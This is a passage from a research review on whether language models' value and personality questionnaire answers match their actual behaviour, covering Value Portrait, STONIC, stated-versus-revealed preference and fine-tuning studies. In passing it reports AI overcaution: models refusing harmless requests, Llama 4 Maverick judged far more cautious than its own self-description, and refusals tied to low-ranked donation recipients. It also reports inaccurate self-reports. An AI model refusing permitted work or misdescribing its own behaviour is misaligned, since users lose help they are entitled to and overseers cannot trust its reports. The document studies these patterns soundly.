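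Models have done badly when researchers have tested invariance directly on personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dorner and colleagues with three models. The models agreed with both ordinary and reversed items, which shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points. Their answers also lacked the five-factor structure found in people, even where Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable. A high alpha for a model's benevolence score therefore does not guarantee that the score means what it does in a person.

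A failed test of invariance doesn't show what went wrong. According to Sühr and colleagues, the questionnaire may be flawed, or the trait may work differently in models, if they have it at all. Comparisons between two models have the same problem, because a questionnaire may suit one better than the other.

If researchers used Value Anchoring to create the variation that the test requires, a passing result would apply to the anchored personas, not to the model without a persona, which is the version most users talk to.

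## Whether the methods agree about the same model

A model that rates benevolence highly on a questionnaire may not favour it when it answers users. Shen and colleagues found evidence of such a gap in the weak links between survey answers and ratings of actions, and Chiu and colleagues found it in the unrelated rankings they got from direct questions and dilemmas. To measure the extent of such disagreements, researchers have given the same models two or more tests and compared the results.

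### Questionnaires and everyday requests

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models the 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ. They then measured how likely each model was to write particular answers to everyday requests.

The requests come from *Value Portrait*, which contains 104 real requests that people had sent to chatbots, posted on Reddit or sent to an advice column. GPT-4o wrote five answers to each request, 520 in all. To link the answers to values, the researchers had 681 people complete the PVQ-21 and rate how similar the answers were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each answer. An answer counts as a benevolence item, for example, if its similarity ratings have a correlation of at least 0.3 with people's benevolence scores.

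Asking readers which value a text expresses would be simpler, but such labels can be misleading. The researchers tested samples from two older datasets and found that the values of the people who agreed with a text matched its label for only 5% of the items in one dataset and 10% in the other.

A sizeable minority of the 286 statistical links that Song and colleagues used may be noise too. If no answer had any real link to a value, chance would produce about 110 positive correlations of 0.3 or more among the 5,200 combinations of answer and value.

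They calculated a generation-probability score for each value:

score = average over requests of [average ln P(answer | request) for the answers linked to the value]

Here P is the probability that the model writes exactly that answer. Suppose benevolence is linked to two answers to one request, with log-probabilities of −80 and −100, and to one answer to another request, with a log-probability of −110. The averages for the two requests are −90 and −110, so benevolence scores their average, −100. If power scores −120, benevolence ranks higher. Long answers have lower probabilities, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the average log-probability per token, and the main result held.

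The table shows the rank correlations between each model's value profiles.

| Model | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 and generation probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3 (235B) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 0.85 | −0.08 |
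| **Average** | **0.74** | **0.31** |

The two questionnaires have the same format and similar items, so they should agree well. The generation probabilities put power higher and hedonism lower than the PVQ-40 did in all eight models. Most of the other differences varied from model to model, so no single correction would turn one profile into the other for every model.

A low correlation could also mean that the questionnaires and the Value Portrait answers measure different things in people too. To check this, Song and colleagues linked answers to values using data from four-fifths of the human participants and tested the links on the rest. The remaining participants identified more with answers that matched their questionnaire profiles, so the two measure something in common in people.

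However, the people rated the answers, whereas the models were scored on how likely they were to write them. In Value Portrait, 44 models rated the same answers and favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over tradition, power and achievement, which is close to the usual questionnaire profile. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from measuring writing instead of rating, and less from using realistic requests.

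Another limitation is that a model might never write anything like the fixed answers. Song and colleagues had each model write ten answers of its own to every request, then ranked these and the five fixed answers from most to least probable. The most probable fixed answer had an average rank of 5.7. That average would have been about 2.7 if the fixed answers had been as probable as the model's own. The fixed answers are plausible but not typical. The researchers describe their method as lying between a questionnaire and unconstrained text.

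### Why questionnaire answers look more orderly

If a model has a stable tendency towards benevolence, it should respond similarly to different benevolence items. On the PVQ-40, the value that an item measures explained 53% of the variation in the models' scores on average, compared with 23% expected by chance. In the generation probabilities, it explained about 4%, no more than chance. In people's ratings of the same answers, it explained only 8%, compared with 2% expected by chance. The models' 4% should therefore be compared with this 8%, not with the 53% from the questionnaire.

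Song and colleagues suggest that models answer questionnaires consistently because they can identify what the items measure. They asked seven of the models whether each item measured a given value or personality trait. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every correct link and no false ones. The average was 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.72 for the PVQ-21, but only 0.09 for Value Portrait. In a personality questionnaire, for example, the word "forgiving" shows that an item measures agreeableness. A Value Portrait item for the same trait is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend. This gap may be exaggerated, because the links in Value Portrait are statistical and human readers might not guess them either.

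To test this explanation more directly, the researchers replaced obvious wording in the questionnaires with descriptions of concrete behaviour. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models. On the PVQ-40, it fell from 53% to 43%, but in only five models, which could be due to chance. The rewritten value items were still fairly easy to recognise (0.63, down from 0.70), so this was a weaker test for values than for personality.

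Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the share explained by the value rose from 42% to 61% on the original PVQ-40 items but stayed at 45% on the rewritten ones. Every pair showed this pattern, although four pairs are too few for statistical significance. Instruction tuning also changed the generation probabilities in similar ways across the four pairs, but these changes did not match those on the questionnaire (average cosine similarity of −0.10).

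The methods differed most clearly when models were given personas. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as a man or a woman, a young or an old person, a left-wing or a right-wing person, and a person with or without a university education. They compared the change in each profile with real differences between these groups in the European Social Survey. The average cosine similarity was 0.60 for the PVQ-40 and 0.47 for the PVQ-21, but −0.03 for generation probabilities. On both questionnaires, the personas changed the profiles at least three times as much as the real groups differ.

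The average of −0.03 combines large positive and negative values. For generation probabilities, the similarity was −0.59 for men and 0.62 for women, and −0.69 for right-wing and 0.65 for left-wing personas. Men and women presumably differ from the average person in opposite directions. If every persona prompt shifted a model's profile in the same way, the similarity would be positive for one group and negative for the other, by about the same amount, as it is here. Persona prompts may therefore change what a model writes without making it write like the group named in the prompt.

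### Rating, choosing and writing about the same situation

Song and colleagues changed both the material and the task, while Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, kept the material fixed and changed the task. They took 5,144 situations from four collections, including Value Portrait and AIRiskDilemmas, and had each model rate every prewritten response separately, choose between pairs of responses in both orders, and write its own answer. They tested 35 configurations of open models, but only 17 gave enough valid answers for a full comparison.

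A model's value profile from ratings typically had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its profile from choices. The typical correlation was 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text. Agreement was lowest, at about 0.04, between the PVQ-40 and free text, which differed in both task and material.

In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. It then chose a different response in all eight comparisons, and its own answer focused on legal options, safety and regaining control.

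Ratings still partly predicted choices. A typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The result passed all the researchers' checks in ten of the 17 configurations and was in the same direction in the other seven.

The figures for free text are less certain because they depend on which program scores the text. ValueLlama, the scoring program from the GPV study, found no value in almost half of the answers, while three other scoring methods found at least one value in 97% of them. Scoring errors lower the correlations, so the true correlation between the models' writing and their choices may be higher than 0.50. No configuration had enough scored text to meet the researchers' standard for this comparison.

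Models were more consistent about their own answers. When Chetvergov and colleagues offered each model a choice between its earlier answer and the prewritten ones, it usually picked its own. On a scale where 1 means always choosing its own answer in both orders and −1 means never doing so, the median was 0.79. This shows that the answers were not arbitrary, but a model could prefer its own answer for its style or completeness rather than the values it expresses.

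### Stated and revealed preferences

*Alignment Revisited* compared how often models favoured a principle in general questions with how often they favoured it in specific situations. The researchers wrote 23 general questions and reworded each one ten times, then described situations in which each option followed a different principle. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

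Some of these departures are not inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it steered a car towards one pedestrian to avoid hitting five. It did not swerve when swerving would hit two people instead of one, but the general question was only about sacrificing one life, so all three responses could be consistent.

In another case, the general question was about human behaviour, while the specific one asked the model to make a choice. The model was first asked whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when they choose a partner. It then had to choose a partner as a character named Peter or Kate. It picked the more attractive person as Peter and the higher earner as Kate, whose looks and income matched Peter's. The difference between Peter and Kate is more revealing than the departure from the general answer, because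 only the gender had changed. GPT-4.1 justified Kate's choice by compatibility and did not mention gender.

The size of the gap also depends on whether a model may decline to choose. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values in 24 models, using direct questions for the stated ranking and AIRiskDilemmas for the revealed one. When the models had to choose in both tests, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely. Letting models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the direct questions raised the correlation across models. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, it rose from about 0.2 to 0.7.

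This makes sense if forced answers add noise. Suppose a model consistently chooses privacy over creativity but shows no preference between justice and respect. If it must choose between justice and respect, its answer may depend on which is listed first, yet that answer counts as much in the ranking as its choice of privacy. If the model can decline to choose, only the clear preference counts.

When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models. They ranked the values using only the non-neutral answers, so a value that a model preferred once and treated as equal 99 times would have a perfect record. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that stated and revealed values conflict, but the neutral answers suggest that many models have no complete ranking.

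The researchers also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and repeated the dilemmas. This improved the match in a few models and worsened it in many, including all the Claude models. A ranking of abstract values may be too vague to settle a particular case, where the model also has to judge how much of each value is at stake.

Question format matters even when the answer is a number. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked models about paying a tax in nine scenarios. When asked for the highest tax it would accept, Haiku, a small Claude model, gave median answers ranging from $575 to $1,650 a year. In a yes-or-no referendum, it accepted $3,000 every time, even though the prompt described a lower income.

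### Whether a preferred reward improves the work

A model can choose between written outcomes without having to work for them, so its choices may not show which outcomes it would work for. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first used the Thurstonian method to rank outcomes in four domains: saving people of particular religions, saving people from particular countries, saving animals, and political policies. The 28 resulting rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

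The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which the sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three model judges compared the two pieces without seeing the promised outcomes.

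Across 8,400 pairs, work done for the preferred reward won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. The 95% confidence interval, from 48.7% to 53.6%, includes 50%, so there was no reliable effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement either.

The judges could detect differences in quality. Adding a plea about the importance of performing well raised the win rate to 76.8%, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised it to 61.2%. When the prize would fund a harmful cause, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for a competition that named no cause. Models therefore do react to what a prize will fund, at least when it is something that training has probably taught them to avoid supporting.

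Zhou and Ackerman tested other explanations. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger effects, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The preferred rewards did not improve on the ordinary prompt, but the plea for effort did, so the models had not already reached their limit.

The models may not have treated the rewards as real. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, *do llms have desires*, one commenter pointed out that it is hard to write a realistic prompt saying that lives depend on an essay. The reply was that a more explicit prompt might cue the model to do what the researchers expect. The test also lacks a human comparison. A conscientious translator might do equally good work for a favourite charity and for one they care little about, despite preferring the first.

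Preferences do carry over to advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, Slama, Souly and colleagues had five frontier models rank possible donation recipients. Rankings from pairwise choices correlated with rankings from a single list at 0.91 to 0.92. When the models advised users in separate conversations on which of two recipients to support, their advice correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low.

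On a reading test in which correct answers would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks in which models act as agents. A model's preferences would therefore influence its advice on where to donate, but the prize probably wouldn't affect how well it helps a user with a competition entry.

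The donation question is similar to the original preference question, which may explain the very high correlations. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models to perform the tasks they picked. The models had similar preferences, so at least some preferences appear when a model has to act on its choice.

### Training a model on survey answers

Researchers can also test the link between survey answers and behaviour by training a model to answer differently. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, wrote 594 statements that express Schwartz's ten values. For each value, they trained a copy of a model to give that value's statements the lowest rating, 1 out of 6, and to rate the others as before. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On statements outside the training data, ratings for the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6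 points on average, while ratings for other values changed much less.

The trained models then judged disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labelled each dispute with a value and predicted which verdict a person less committed to it would favour. In one example, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A person who cares less about security should be readier to blame the refusal. The researchers measured the change in the verdicts as:

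gain = change in P(predicted verdict) − change in P(opposite verdict) + 0.5 × change in P(third verdict)

If the probability of blaming the refusal rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and that of excusing it falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the gain is 20%. The average gain over copies trained on unchanged ratings was 18.5% for Qwen3 8B, 10.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.1% for Falcon3 7B. Qwen3's gain is equivalent to moving about nine percentage points of probability from one verdict to the opposite one.

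Lowering self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence or universalism changed the verdicts as predicted in all three models, but lowering conformity did not in any of them, even though its survey ratings had fallen. Most of the conformity statements used words about following rules or showing restraint. When Nie and colleagues rewrote them to describe actions, the gain became positive in all three models, at 2% to 4%. Rewriting statements about self-direction, benevolence and universalism to use words about rules or restraint reduced the gains. The models may therefore have learned about particular kinds of wording as well as values.

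The copies trained to rate achievement low also earned fewer points in the MACHIAVELLI games. Training copies to rate power low had mixed effects, perhaps because the statements were about legitimate influence and recognition, while the games measure harmful power-seeking.

These results show that survey answers and moral judgements can depend on something shared inside the network. But the training may have strengthened a weak connection between the two, so an ordinary model's survey answers may not predict its judgements.

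### Three explanations for the disagreement

When two methods give different results for the same model, one of them may be wrong, they may measure different things, or the model may have no stable value to measure.

If one method is wrong, it is most likely the questionnaire, because models can recognise its items and give the answers that suit a helpful assistant. Replacing human concepts with ones made for chatbots does not solve the problem. Contreras wrote 300 items for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, covering habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. The models answered consistently, but their descriptions of themselves correlated at only 0.09 on average with human ratings of their behaviour. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less cautious than the average model, while people rated it as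 far more cautious. The correlation was moderate only for wordiness (0.40), and that could be due to chance.

The other methods have faults too. Value Portrait's links are noisy, and judges disagree about free text. Using a model judge to decide which method is right could also mislead researchers. Contreras found that models' descriptions of how well they adapt to users correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's.

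The donation study supports the view that the methods measure different things. The preferences predicted advice almost perfectly but had little or no consistent effect on performance, so faulty measurement of the preferences cannot explain the difference. Advising someone and trying harder are different kinds of behaviour. The STONIC results also fit this explanation, since judging a response was more closely related to choosing one than to writing one. Abels and colleagues similarly found that predictions from choice tests differed from what models did in games. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own earnings, while the results for the partner and the environment depended on the game and the model.

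The neutral answers in the study by Mahajan and colleagues are the best evidence that some values have no stable order. The conflicting answers about the tax also support this. But some preferences are stable, because the donation preferences stayed the same across separate conversations and two methods. A model may have a firm preference between two charities and none between justice and respect. An overall correlation mixes both kinds of comparison, so a moderate correlation could come from a few stable preferences and many arbitrary ones.

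People's values and actions also diverge. Heilman and Kusev found a correlation of only 0.26 between caring about others and generosity. This isn't comparable to the 0.31 that Song and colleagues found for models, because the human figure measures whether people who care more also give more, while the figure for models measures whether two tests put one model's values in the same order.

A fair comparison requires people and models to take the same two tests. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) gave both a game in which players estimate which target is most likely to be defended and then choose one to attack. People attacked the target they thought most likely to be defended 24.7% of the time. An ordinary model did so almost every time, but versions trained on a quarter of the human data from all eight groups did so about 24% of the time. The study measured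 beliefs about an opponent, not values, but it shows that the gap between estimate and choice can be much larger in a model than in people, and that training can reduce it.

The causes of inconsistency may also differ between people and models. Someone who values helping others may not help because they are tired or short of money. Neither reason applies to a model that recommends generosity in one answer and self-interest in the next, so researchers have to look for the cause in the prompt, the training or the test.
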